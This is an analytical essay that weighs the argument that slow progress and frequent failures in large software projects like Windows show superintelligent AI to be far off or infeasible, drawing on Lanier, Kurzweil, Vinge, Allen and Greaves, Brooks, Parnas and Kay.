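# The Microsoft Windows Objection: Does Slow Progress in Software Engineering Show That Superintelligent AI Is Infeasible?

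## What does the objection say, and who has made it?

The Microsoft Windows objection is a label for a family of arguments against the prospect of very capable artificial intelligence. The reasoning is that programmers build large programs such as Windows slowly and with many faults because they have no general theory of software to build on. A program that could think as well as a person would be harder to write than Windows, so nobody should expect one soon, and a program that thinks far better than any person may be impossible. Computer scientists, software developers and at least one novelist have made such arguments since 2000, usually in answer to predictions that machines would overtake people within a few decades.

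Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. The match can only be rough because abilities don't fall on a single scale. Sotala (2007), in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, pointed out that a calculator already multiplies better than any person, yet no manager would hire one to train as an accountant. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Much of the older debate was about the Singularity, which Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described as the moment when technology produces beings who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". On this view, nobody can predict what happens after that moment.

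Software engineering is the practice of designing, writing, testing and maintaining large programs. Windows is an obvious example of such a program. It is an operating system, which controls a computer's hardware and lets other programs use it, and many people have used it and seen it crash. Windows turned forty in November 2025, as Slashdot's *As Windows Turns 40, Microsoft Faces an AI Backlash* noted, and one of the world's richest companies has worked on it throughout. Windows should therefore be very good if money and time are enough to make a large program good.

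### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Large programs improve slowly, and large software projects often fail.
2. They do so because programmers share no unifying theory, meaning a small set of principles from which they could predict how a design will behave before they build it. Without one, the results of one project do little for the next.
3. A mind is a program, and at least as large a program as an operating system.
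4. So human-level AI is far off, and superintelligence is infeasible.

Premise 1 is a track record, which by itself supports only a guess that the future will resemble the past. The argument depends mostly on Premise 2, which gives a cause that would apply to a mind as well as to Windows. If large programs go wrong for some other reason, such as companies shipping them early to beat a rival, then the history of Windows is little evidence about a laboratory that can take its time. Someone could also accept that a mind is a program in some sense without accepting the further assumption in Premise 3 that people would have to write it piece by piece, as they write Windows. The argument also assumes that no theory will turn up in the meantime.

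The last step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, needs an extra argument, because many advocates of the Singularity expect a human-level AI to make itself more capable by repeatedly rewriting its own software. An objector can answer that such an AI would be one more programmer working on an enormous program without a theory, and would get stuck where human programmers do. James Bach, a software tester, argued along these lines in 2007 on the website Satisfice. He reasoned that a program able to take over from humanity would need a still more masterful program to debug it, which would need another, and so on without end. He predicted that a "Complexity Barrier" would defeat the Singularity.

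The regress depends on the idea that only a superior mind can find the faults in a mind, but ordinary programming practice is evidence against that. A simple test can expose errors in a far more complex program by comparing its output with known answers. In a comment under *AI, buggy software, and the Singularity* (2010), the technology writer David Wood described the opposite process, in which an AI that fixes one bug in itself is then better able to find a harder one, and the repairs build on each other, possibly within an afternoon. The dispute depends on how quickly successive repairs get harder, and neither Bach nor Wood had evidence about that.

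### Never, not soon, or not by a small team

The objection can end in any of three conclusions, which people often run together. The premises support them very unequally.

One conclusion is that nobody can ever build human-level AI, or superintelligence. Showing this would require identifying a barrier that no amount of time or skill can overcome. One such argument is that the brain is a complex system, that a machine of human-level intelligence would have to emulate it, and that mathematics cannot model such systems well enough to predict them. But that argument does not depend on the record of software engineering. The Windows example even points away from impossibility, since Microsoft did build Windows.

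A more modest conclusion is that nobody will build human-level AI soon. Forecasting this requires estimating both how fast the work is progressing and how much remains, since even slow work can finish soon if little is left. If premise 2 is right, the record of software engineering is evidence about the pace, but it doesn't show how much work remains.

The remaining conclusion is that no lone programmer or small team will build human-level AI, because no small team builds an operating system to modern standards. Even if that is true, AI could still arrive quickly if a large company or a government puts enough people and money into the work. Of the three conclusions, this one follows most easily from the premises and is the weakest challenge to the idea of superintelligence.

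### Lanier on hardware and software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, gave the argument its fullest early form. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked what he called cybernetic totalism, a set of beliefs that culminated in the prediction that computers would become "the ultra-intelligent masters of physical matter and life", perhaps around 2020. Believers relied on Moore's law, which Lanier stated as a doubling of computing speed for a given cost every year and a half or so. He accepted the law but denied that anything similar held for software. Programmers did not seem able to write software much better as computers got much faster. He called this the "Great Shame of computer science".

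His example for non-technical readers was a program that indexes the files on a laptop so that the owner can search them. Around 1990 the job took his machine about an hour. In 2000, on a laptop that was faster and roomier in every respect, he had to let it run overnight. Lanier gave several reasons for this sort of thing:

- Many methods of computation scale badly, so that doubling the size of a problem more than doubles the work. (A program that compares every item with every other has four times as many comparisons to make when the number of items doubles.)
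- The parts of a system grow at different rates. Hard disks had grown faster than the connections to them, and a bottleneck formed.
- Old code accumulates, and pieces that programmers wrote for different purposes clash in small ways. Lanier traced much of this to brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail completely when one small part is wrong.
- Programmers in a hurry make choices that burden whoever comes next, and Moore's law adds to the hurry by shortening the time between one version and the next.

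Lanier then applied this to AI. Before computers can design their own successors, somebody must write the software that starts the process, and "humans have given absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". He doubted that software would evolve by itself, as living things did. Ten years of research on evolving programs had produced some impressive isolated results but had not improved software in general. In nature, too, fast changes are small: germs adapt to a new drug in a short time, but would need a very long time to become owls. Lanier came closest to premise 2 when he said that many AI researchers had stopped trying to understand how their systems worked and now practised a craft.

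Lanier's evidence is mostly his experience as a programmer, and a single laptop cannot establish a trend. His conclusion is also more guarded than his tone. He wrote that computers will not become virtuoso engineers *if* the past half century of software is a guide to the next. He saw no sign that Moore's law could outrun the difficulties "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", which leaves room for the theory that, according to the objection, is missing. He also left open whether software is unwieldy because people make mistakes or because of what software is, and he claimed only metaphorical support for the second view. He thought no question mattered more to the future of mankind if the Singularity scenarios had any credibility. Lanier therefore concluded only that superintelligent AI would not arrive soon. He forecast a "planet of helpdesks", where nearly everybody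 works at keeping bad software running.

The essay also contains a joke that captures the objection. A Windows crash stops a race of superintelligent robots just as they are about to consume humanity, and the robots are left begging people to reboot them.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts Lanier was attacking, replied the following summer in *One Half of an Argument* (2001). Lanier had meanwhile added, in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), that a curve can rise exponentially for a while and then stop. A dinosaur who plotted its ancestors' growth, he argued, might have concluded that its descendants would one day touch the moon. Kurzweil answered that a better price always gives a technology an advantage, while a larger body may not help an animal, and observed in passing that many of Lanier's frustrations had to do with Windows. He attributed the rest to "engineer's pessimism",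 the tendency of people immersed in a hard problem to underestimate what their field will achieve. In 1985, he recalled, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome could not believe that anyone would finish it in fifteen years.

Kurzweil cited a speech recognition package that cost $5,000 in 1985 and had a vocabulary of 1,000 words; by 2001, one with 100,000 words cost $50, though faster processors must account for part of that improvement. He said that teams of three or four people at his companies did in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do twenty-five years before. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubles about every six years, and the price-performance of processors about every year. Over twenty-five years, those rates would multiply software productivity by about 18 and hardware price-performance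 by about 33 million. Kurzweil therefore agreed with Lanier that software lags far behind hardware, but they disagreed about whether programmers would have to close the gap by hand. Kurzweil expected to take the methods of intelligence from the brain, and to use techniques in which a system organises itself and its designer does not specify every part.

### Vinge's "Age of Failed Dreams"

In a talk in February 2007, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who had done much to popularise the idea of the Singularity, discussed why it might not happen. The most plausible explanation he could offer was that people never work out how to "do the software". He described how such a future might come about and called its early years the Age of Failed Dreams.

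In Vinge's scenario, projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail in increasingly spectacular ways, some so badly that no amount of money can disguise the failure and they must be abandoned. He cited the FBI, air traffic control and the American tax authority as places where this had already happened. Customers then see less reason to buy faster machines that nobody can use properly. Manufacturers slow down their plans, and Moore's law ends even though no physical limit is in sight. Research on new chip materials also stagnates, partly because it had relied on each new generation of computers. By then, few people are surprised that human-level AI has not appeared. Vinge imagined nerds in old folks' homes in 2040, wandering about and asking where the Singularity is.

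Vinge's scenario differs from Lanier's. For Lanier, hardware keeps improving while software stays mediocre, so a late breakthrough in software could run on very powerful machines. In Vinge's scenario, bad software eventually holds back hardware too, which makes recovery harder. The first symptom Vinge listed was "Software creation continues as the province of software engineering", meaning that people would go on making programs roughly as they did in 2007. If that changed, it would be an observable sign that the objection was going wrong, which most versions of the objection don't offer. Vinge himself did not expect the Age of Failed Dreams, and said in the same talk that he still regarded the Singularity as the most likely future short of a catastrophe.

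### A mind and an operating system

The comparison with an operating system came up directly in 2009, in an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. One commenter asked why a single intelligent person with a modern computer and a sufficiently unorthodox idea couldn't build AGI. Another pointed to Linux, an operating system that volunteers and companies develop in the open. Linus Torvalds, who started it, had personally written only about two percent of its kernel, the core of the system. The second commenter argued that a mind ought to be harder to build than an operating system, so it would take more than one person with an idea.

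The reply was that no law of nature requires a cause to be as large as its effect, and that the missing key to AGI might fit on a T-shirt. In support, the first commenter noted that several huge AI projects had already failed miserably. The defender of the Linux comparison gave up the "ought" but kept the inference that if other software projects take more than one person, AGI probably will too. Even a self-improving AI, the defender argued, must first reach the point where it can improve itself. The defender also thought the failed projects proved little, because if AGI needs both a deep insight and a huge effort, projects with only the effort would fail. The other side agreed that it might take both.

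This exchange applies the objection to small teams and contains no argument about dates. The Linux figure also supports the objection less clearly than it seems to, because Torvalds wrote the first version largely alone and the other 98 percent came once there was something to add to. A small team that finds the right starting point may not have to write most of the later code itself.

Wood responded to a related version of the objection a few months later. He reported that some people with long experience of software doubted that anyone could make a program as complex as a human-level AI reliable enough to work. He answered first that developers reach the quality their customers insist on. Users of desktop programs put up with bugs, so companies ship programs that have them, while developers of mission-critical software work to a far higher standard at a far higher cost. He also mentioned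 Singularity, a Microsoft research operating system in which every program and device driver runs in isolation, unable to share memory with the others or alter its own code. His second answer was that a mind can be both intelligent and faulty, as the human brain is. That seems right, but it deals only with the complaint that complex software is unreliable, not the complaint that it is slow to write.

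### Allen and Greaves: the complexity brake

The best-known statement came in October 2011 from Paul Allen, who had co-founded Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves. Their article in *MIT Technology Review*, "The Singularity Isn't Near", took its title from Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, broke the article down into steps in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015). Slightly shortened, they run:

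1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, people need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, or a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent to a brain that they create from scratch.
3. A detailed understanding by 2045 is unlikely. Science has only scraped the surface of human cognition, so it would have to speed up massively, and it shows no sign of doing so. Discoveries come irregularly, and each advance reveals a more complicated level beneath it.
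4. Duplication by 2045 is unlikely. Even a good scan of a brain leaves open how the parts behave, and knowledge of that is scant and not growing exponentially.
5. Creation from scratch by 2045 is unlikely. AI research appears to be far from it, is not improving exponentially, and meets the same growing complexity.
6. So there will be no human-level AI by 2045.

Allen and Greaves called the obstacle in steps 3 and 5 the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quoted the central passage, in which they argued that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so that understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more". For step 4, Allen and Greaves argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching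 the Singularity* repeated this example.

According to premise 2, progress is slow because there is no theory, whereas Allen and Greaves's complexity brake slows progress because the subject gets more intricate the further one studies it. A good theory would release that brake by letting scientists derive many details from a few principles instead of cataloguing them one at a time. Allen and Greaves's argument therefore assumes that no such theory of the brain, or of intelligence, would arrive before 2045. They gave reasons to think one unlikely, chiefly the irregular pace of past discoveries, but that is a poor reason to confidently rule one out, because an unpredictable discovery may also come early.

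Step 5 is the weakest of the six. It covers every way of making an intelligent machine that does not copy a brain, and it rests on an impression of how AI research was going in 2011. Others had already questioned whether builders need to understand what they build. McCabe (2008), in *Singularity Objections*, noted that evolution produced the human mind without a designer, so people with enough computing power might produce an artificial one by a similar process without ever learning how it works. AI Impacts argued more generally that the disputed claims all concern rates of progress, that people with at least as much expertise disagree with them, and that the article does not offer enough support to settle the matter. Nobody can work out whether the work will reach a given point by a given year just from a description of progress as slow and the goal as distant.

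Within a week or so, Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he had borrowed, because the article cited only an essay from 2001 and did not address the book's arguments. His case against anything like a complexity brake dated from his answer to Lanier, where he had argued that the genome, which specifies how a brain grows, holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than the program Microsoft Word. Much of the intricacy visible under a microscope would then result from a fairly compact set of growth processes plus experience, and nobody would have to understand or write all of it separately. He had also pointed to working computer models of more than a dozen brain regions that process sound, and had expected detailed models of all of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years.

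Kurzweil and his critics disagree about whether progress in understanding the brain speeds up or slows down. Kurzweil measured the speed of scanners, the number of neuron models and the size of the clusters that researchers could simulate, all of which were increasing. Allen and Greaves looked at how much remained unexplained, which was also increasing. Both trends can be real, and neither measures how close anyone is to a working mind.

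Allen and Greaves did not conclude that superintelligence is infeasible. They wrote, "We suppose this kind of singularity might one day occur", but thought it would be "a very long time coming". When someone posted the article to LessWrong under the heading *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, several readers were unmoved. One suggested that few of them believed in Kurzweil's schedule anyway, remarking that more commenters on the site believed in the God of the Bible. Another reader thought this only a slight exaggeration. Another objected that Allen focused too much on copying human intelligence, as if nothing else could bring about a singularity.

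## How slowly has software engineering improved, and is a missing theory the reason?

Complaints about slow, unreliable software are as old as the name "software engineering". In October 1968 NATO's science committee brought more than fifty people who made, used or taught about computers to Garmisch, in Germany, for a conference of that name. Naur and Randell (1969), in *Software Engineering*, recorded that the organisers chose the phrase to provoke, because it implied that software makers needed "theoretical foundations and practical disciplines" like those of older branches of engineering. The name therefore implied something close to premise 2 from the start.

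### From Garmisch to Windows Vista

The participants worried about the gap between what customers hoped for from a large system and what they got. IBM's operating system OS/360 had disappointed people, and two others, TSS/360 and Multics, had taken much longer than anyone wanted. This became known as the "software crisis", but the participants disagreed about how bad things were. One pointed out that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well. Another disliked the word "crisis" because only large systems had such trouble, not programs for sorting or payroll. A third thought that programmers were making great progress but that the demands on them were growing even faster.

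Historians have since cast further doubt on the crisis. Hellige (2006) called the usual description of it "greatly exaggerated". Haigh (2010), in *Crisis, What Crisis?*, found the phrase "software crisis" only in the editors' own text, not in the remarks they quoted. The phrase spread in the 1970s mainly through Edsger Dijkstra, a computer scientist who wanted mathematicians to replace nearly all working programmers. Most attendees at Garmisch did research on operating systems and programming languages. Nobody represented the managers who ran business computing or the companies that sold software as a product. The conference is decent evidence that a few very ambitious projects had gone badly, but only weak evidence about software in general.

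Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, made the best-known forecast about the pace of improvement. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He expected that many smaller innovations, pursued with discipline, would together give a tenfold gain, so his forecast was less pessimistic than people often suggest when they quote it. He also thought software progress seemed slow because people compared it with computer hardware, whose price-performance had improved a millionfold in thirty years, a gain no other technology had matched since civilisation began.

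Kurzweil, an optimist, and Brooks, a sceptic, described similar rates of progress. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the productivity of programmers doubles every six years. At that rate it roughly triples in a decade and takes twenty years to grow tenfold, which is within Brooks's limit.

Windows Vista is an example of a troubled software project. Microsoft released Windows XP in October 2001 and planned a modest successor, code-named Longhorn, for 2003. It then added a new way of storing files, a new graphics system and much else to the plan, and by the summer of 2004 the pieces would not work together. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Jim Allchin, who ran Windows development, told Bill Gates that July that Longhorn wasn't going to work. Microsoft threw out much of the code, gave up the new file storage and started again from the code of Windows Server 2003. It released the result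 as Windows Vista to businesses in November 2006 and to home users in January 2007, more than five years after XP. Vista had about 50 million lines of code, compared with estimates of 35 to 45 million for XP. Many buyers found it slow, and much of their existing equipment didn't work with it at first.

Windows 7 came out in October 2009, less than three years after Vista went on sale. It kept most of Vista's code, and users liked it. No theory of software had emerged in between. Microsoft had put different people in charge and planned the work more tightly, and the makers of printers and graphics cards had had time to catch up. Since Microsoft succeeded without a new theory, something other than a missing theory must have caused much of Vista's trouble.

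### Counting failures

One product can't establish a trend, so writers on the subject usually turn to surveys. In November 2025 Robert Charette, who had covered software failures for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum for twenty years, reviewed the record there in *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing*. He reported that annual global spending on information technology, adjusted for inflation, had more than tripled since 2005, from $1.7 trillion to $5.6 trillion, but that success rates had "not markedly improved". He told readers not to expect AI coding tools to rescue large projects soon. Nielsen (2025), in *How IT Managers Fail Software Projects*, highlighted two of the review's figures for the United States in 2022: $1.81 trillion lost to failures of software already in operation, and another $260 billion spent on failed development.

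The larger of those sums is a poor measure of how well programmers work. When a hospital or an airline runs on software, a fault costs more than it did when the organisation ran on paper, so the bill would rise even if programs had fewer faults. Failed development is more relevant. Coding Horror's *The Long, Dismal History of Software Project Failure* repeated the typical case of the British grocer J Sainsbury. Goods were stuck in its depots, so it wrote off the $526 million it had put into an automated supply system and hired about 3,000 extra clerks to stock the shelves by hand.

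How common such cases are depends on what counts as failure. In the 2005 IEEE Spectrum article *Why Software Fails*, Charette counted only projects that their owners abandoned before delivery or shortly after. He gave 5 percent as a cautious overall rate and, from his decades as a consultant, put the rate at 15 to 20 percent for projects with budgets of $10 million or more. A 1994 survey by the Standish Group, a research firm, is probably the most quoted of all. It reported a success rate of 16.2 percent, counting a project as a success only if it finished on time, within budget and with every feature in the original plan. Schindler reported that 31 percent of the projects in that survey had been abandoned. The other unsuccessful projects were "challenged", meaning they were finished late, over budget or with features missing.

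So one writer could say that about one project in twenty fails, and another that five in six do. The stricter count is seriously flawed because it compares each project with its own first estimate, so it tests forecasting as much as programming. A company could raise its score by padding its estimates. Brooks argued that clients cannot specify a modern program correctly until they have tried some versions of it. If he was right, a team that listens to its users and changes the plan is working well, but it scores worse in the survey for doing so.

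The data are also thin. Charette, in *Lessons From a Decade of IT Failures*, admitted that reliable information about failed projects is hard to find, and companies have obvious reasons to keep quiet. Many academic papers that mention a software crisis rely, through their citations, on a single Standish survey from 1994. Later Standish figures show improvement. According to Schindler, the share of successes had risen from 16 to 35 percent by 2006, and the share of outright failures had fallen from 31 to 19 percent. Anyone who trusts the survey enough to cite its 1994 results should accept the improvement too. Charette's flat trend mostly covers the years after 2006, so both accounts can be true.

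A flat success rate is also compatible with growing skill if people keep attempting harder projects. Nobody has measured the difficulty of software projects well enough to correct for this, but the participant at Garmisch described the same pattern when he said that demand was outrunning progress. Kurzweil made the same point about slow personal computers, arguing that faster machines would soon have removed the delays if users had been willing to freeze the features of their programs, but users always wanted more.

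*Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, written for the anniversary of the NATO conferences, distinguishes software that a company writes once and sells to many customers from large systems built to order for a single customer. The first kind, which includes Windows, hardly existed in 1968 and has since been very successful. Some systems of the second kind still have the troubles of 1968. Brooks thought the rise of the mass market for software was the most profound long-run trend in his field, because selling a program to *n* users in effect multiplies its developers' productivity by *n*. The surveys don't measure that gain because they count projects.

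### What improved quickly

In Kurzweil's example of speech recognition software, the price fell a hundredfold between 1985 and 2001 while the vocabulary grew a hundredfold, a ten-thousandfold improvement in words per dollar. The newer program could also handle continuous speech, unlike the old one, and needed five minutes of training on a speaker's voice instead of three hours.

It is hard to say how much of that gain came from better software. If computing speed for a given cost doubled every year and a half, the rate Lanier used, hardware improved about 1,600-fold over those sixteen years. That leaves a factor of about six for everything else, including the savings from selling many more copies. At Kurzweil's own rate of one doubling a year, hardware improved about 65,000-fold, which is more than the whole gain. Words per dollar is a crude measure that ignores the better accuracy, but the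 example doesn't show that software kept pace with chips.

Measured gains in algorithms, the step-by-step methods by which programs solve problems, are better evidence. Martin Grötschel, a mathematician in Berlin, looked at a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped it up by a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms by about 43,000, for a combined 43-millionfold improvement. This was an unusually good case. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed 113 families of algorithms in 2021 and found that about half had improved little or not at all since their invention, while 14 percent had improved enormously.

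Still, software in some areas has improved much faster than Moore's law, although Lanier denied that it shows anything like Moore's law. People can state the problems in those areas exactly in mathematics, so everyone can agree on what a better answer would be, which isn't true of most work on an operating system.

### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks explained the difference with a distinction he took from Aristotle. *Essential* difficulty comes from the problem a program has to solve, while *accidental* difficulty comes from the tools and methods programmers happen to have. In a program that calculates income tax, the tax rules are essential because no tool can remove them. Keeping track of where each number is stored in memory is accidental, and modern programming languages do it automatically.

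Brooks argued that the big gains of the past had all come from removing accidental difficulty. High-level languages had made programmers at least five times as productive by letting them write something closer to ordinary formulas than to machine instructions. Time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once, let programmers see results immediately instead of waiting for hours and losing track of what they were doing. Each such gain has a limit. For instance, once a computer responds within about a tenth of a second, people no longer notice any delay, so a faster response doesn't help.

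His forecast then follows by arithmetic. If a fraction *a* of all effort goes on accidental difficulty, removing all of that difficulty multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). Productivity doubles if *a* is one half, but a tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine tenths, and Brooks doubted that it was anywhere near that high. He had no measurements, so his forecast depends on his judgement that most of a programmer's day went on deciding what the program should do.

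Brooks's comparison of programmers with physicists suggests why the essential part might resist theory. Physicists also study very complicated things, but they trust that simple principles lie underneath. Einstein thought there must be simple explanations because God is not capricious. Brooks wrote that programmers can't rely on this, since much of what they must master is "arbitrary complexity". A program has to fit in with many institutions and other systems, which differ only because different people designed them. A physicist can predict a stone's fall while ignoring most details of the stone, but a programmer who ignores most details of the tax code will get the tax wrong.

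If Brooks is right, much of software has no underlying theory to discover, whereas premise 2 suggests that software lacks a theory it could have had, as chemistry once lacked the periodic table. A complete theory of payroll programs would have to contain the payroll rules of every country and company, so it would be no shorter than the programs. Writing such programs would then be slow because payrolls, printers and file formats are full of other people's arbitrary decisions, and that slowness would carry over to another kind of program only if that program also consisted mostly of such decisions.

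### Small changes with large effects

David Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of military software, gave a different reason why software is unreliable. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, because he thought nobody could write trustworthy software for it. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins with what makes other kinds of engineering reliable.

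Most traditional engineering deals with continuous systems, in which small changes to the input cause small changes to the output. Wordyard (2007) illustrated this with the volume knob of a radio. Someone who knows how loud the radio is at two settings can work out what happens in between. An engineer can therefore test a bridge or an amplifier at a few points and trust the mathematics for the rest. Software has the brittleness that Lanier complained of because it is a discrete system. It jumps from one state to another, and nothing limits how different the next state may be. One wrong character can stop a program altogether, or do nothing for years until a rare combination of events triggers it.

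Testing can't make up for a missing theory, because programs have too many states to check. A program with only 100 independent yes-or-no settings has about 10³⁰ states, and a machine that checked a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years. Computer chips are discrete too, but engineers build them largely from many copies of small circuits and can test each kind of circuit completely. Programs seldom contain that kind of repetition, because programmers merge parts that are alike.

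Parnas somewhat overstated how reassuring continuity is. The weather is a continuous system, yet tiny disturbances in it grow until forecasts fail within a couple of weeks. Engineers, however, can choose designs that stay well behaved and keep them within their normal range. Programmers can do some of this too, by isolating the parts of a system so that a fault in one doesn't spread. Parnas himself recommended dividing programs into modules that hide their inner workings from each other. He argued that this reduces surprises but doesn't eliminate them, because the modules still interact in more ways than anyone can keep in mind.

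Parnas did not think that the mathematics was missing either. Logic can describe discrete systems exactly, and many researchers hoped it would do for software what calculus does for mechanical engineering. But the formulas that described a program were often harder to understand than the program itself, and the proofs of correctness he had seen covered well under 500 lines of code. Programmers had a theory of sorts but couldn't calculate with it at the scale they needed. A result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936 also shows that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, so no theory can predict the behaviour of all software before anyone runs it. But engineers only need to predict the behaviour of the bridges they choose to build, not of every possible structure, and programmers can likewise choose to write programs designed to be predictable.

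### Where programmers do have a theory

In a few areas they have had a good theory for decades, and the effects are instructive.

Parsing means working out the structure of a text, such as a line of code, according to a grammar. Every compiler has to do this to translate a programming language into machine instructions. IBM's first Fortran compiler, built in the 1950s, took about 18 person-years. Around the same time, Noam Chomsky classified grammars by the kind of machine needed to recognise them, and in 1965 Donald Knuth described a large class of grammars that a computer can parse efficiently in a single pass. Programmers could then write down a grammar and have a tool generate the parser. Better computers and languages also helped, but because the theory replaced the hardest guesswork with routine methods, students can now write a small compiler in one term.

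Relational databases are a similar case. In 1970 Edgar Codd of IBM proposed storing data as tables and defined a small set of operations on them, with algebraic laws like those of arithmetic. A user can ask for all customers in Leeds who owe money without saying how to find them. Because the laws show which sequences of operations give the same answer, the database can compare many of them and choose a fast one. Before that, a programmer had to work out the search steps by hand and often rewrite them when the data changed.

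Verification, the mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, has also moved well beyond Parnas's 500 lines. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof for seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including building tools, while designing and writing the kernel took a little over two. It showed that whole classes of common error are absent, as long as the hardware and a few other parts behave as the proof assumes. In this case, theory made software far more reliable but much slower to produce. As Brooks had warned, a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and getting the specification right is often the hardest part.

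Windows has had some benefit as well. In Windows XP, drivers caused about 85 percent of the crashes that users reported. A driver is a small program that operates a device such as a printer or graphics card, and the device's manufacturer usually writes it. Microsoft researchers developed a tool that checks mathematically whether a driver follows the rules for interacting with the kernel, and the company began giving it to driver writers in 2006. The tool covers a few dozen rules, which is far from proving Windows correct, but it targeted the source of most crashes.

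So premise 2 is false as a general claim but roughly true of large systems as a whole. Brooks came close to saying where a theory is possible. He noted that tools that generate a program from a description of the problem work when a few numbers can describe the problem, several methods of solution are already known, and there are explicit rules for choosing between them. Parsing and database queries meet these conditions fairly well, but building software that every office in the world will want to use does not.

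### Personal computing in 20,000 lines

Alan Kay, who helped invent the modern personal computer at Xerox's research centre PARC in the 1970s, tried to find out how much of a system like Windows is necessary. In the years up to 2012, his group rebuilt the main functions of personal computing from scratch, roughly what people do with an operating system, an office suite, a web browser and an email program. They aimed to do this in about 20,000 lines of code, which would fill a 400-page book at 50 lines a page.

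The group invented a small language for each kind of job and then wrote the job very briefly in it. One graphics system drew everything on the screen, from single letters to whole windows, so a programmer could make windows rotate, including their text, by adding only two lines. The tools for building languages took fewer than 2,000 lines, and another language could be added with one or two hundred more. For internet connections, the group wrote a parser that read the diagrams in the official specification and treated them as the program. That took fewer than 200 lines, where ordinary versions take many thousands. This approach depended on theory, since the small languages were easy to build only because people understand parsing so well.

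Vista's 50 million lines are 2,500 times the small system's 20,000. If the small system did the same work, more than 99.9 percent of Windows would be accidental, and Brooks's guess about the nine tenths would look badly wrong. Kay believed something like this. In a talk that a commenter quoted in HN Theater's *Is it really "Complex"?*, he said the needless complication was hundreds or perhaps thousands of times the real complexity, and he scoffed at the idea that Windows or Office held 120 million lines of actual content. He said a small group at PARC had written an operating system, a language, an application and a user interface in about ten thousand lines.

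But he added that PARC had been able to build its own computers, which made "a huge difference". The later system was easier to keep small for related reasons. It ran on top of an existing operating system that handled the hardware, so it didn't need drivers for thousands of devices, and it did not have to run programs that people had bought ten years earlier. Its admirers conceded that it was slow and hoped that someone would design chips to suit it. As a research prototype, it also lacked most of the translations, accessibility features and security fixes that a commercial product accumulates over the years. In the same discussion, a programmer who had collected the surviving pieces said that the live system was hard to start.

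Another difference is that Kay's group was rebuilding something that already existed and that it knew as well as anyone alive. Parnas's work helps to explain why this matters. He had found that people can settle a system's requirements in advance only when they have built a similar one before. Even with this advantage, the group needed years. The 20,000 lines measure how short the program can be once people know what to build, not how much work it takes to find that out.

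Kay and Brooks would probably classify the same code differently. Brooks counted the need to fit in with other people's systems as essential, because redesigning the software alone can't remove it. Kay wanted to redesign the hardware and everything else too, which would remove most of it. Brooks's classification is realistic for Microsoft, which has hundreds of millions of customers with old printers, but Kay's is closer for somebody starting a new kind of program that doesn't have to be compatible with anything. A large part of the size of Windows, possibly most of it, is therefore a poor guide to how big other ambitious programs have to be.

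### Other reasons for bad software

Charette wrote in the 2025 review that the overwhelming majority of software project failures involve known and avoidable causes, such as unrealistic goals and unmanaged risks, which books and official inquiries have described for decades. This is evidence against the lack of a theory being the main cause, since projects would then mostly fail in ways that nobody could have foreseen. A theory might still help with one cause on his list, the inability to handle a project's complexity. *The Software Wars*, an article in The American Scholar by a former lead programmer, compares software with civil engineering in a way that supports premise 2. When wind brought down the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, engineers worked out why and changed how they design bridges, but programmers who find the cause of a failure can mostly just try not to repeat it. On this view,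 known mistakes keep recurring because there is no theory to turn the lessons into rules of design.

That may explain some of it, but several other causes would operate even if a theory existed. One is compatibility, and Vista and Kay's project both show how much it matters. Another is changing requirements, which bridges rarely face after they open. Brooks observed that all successful software gets changed, because people who like a program try it on jobs it was never meant for, and because it usually outlives the machine it first ran on.

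Keith Curtis, a former Microsoft programmer, blamed slow progress in AI on a lack of code sharing. In Lifeboat Foundation's *Software and the Singularity*, he argued that computers were already fast enough for AI but software held it back, because AI code was "either proprietary or written by small teams of programmers". Sharing surely saves effort, since otherwise each company has to solve the same problem again. But Curtis didn't compare shared with unshared work, and the Linux kernel is a discouraging example. Anyone may read and reuse its code, yet its developers still had to support many kinds of hardware. In early 2025 the kernel passed 40 million lines, more than half of them drivers.

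Incentives probably matter more than a missing theory. One speaker at Garmisch described the howls of anguish that greeted the SDS Sigma 7 computer, although its operating system was substantially better than an older one that IBM's customers had used contentedly for years. The manufacturer had promised far more than it could deliver, and the speaker wondered whether the fault lay with the programmers or the sales office. Parnas noted that companies release a program when the rate at which they find new errors falls to a level managers will accept. And because software never wears out, a company that wants to sell it to the same people twice has to add something to it. The programmer in The American Scholar pointed out that this has more to do with economics than with technical progress.

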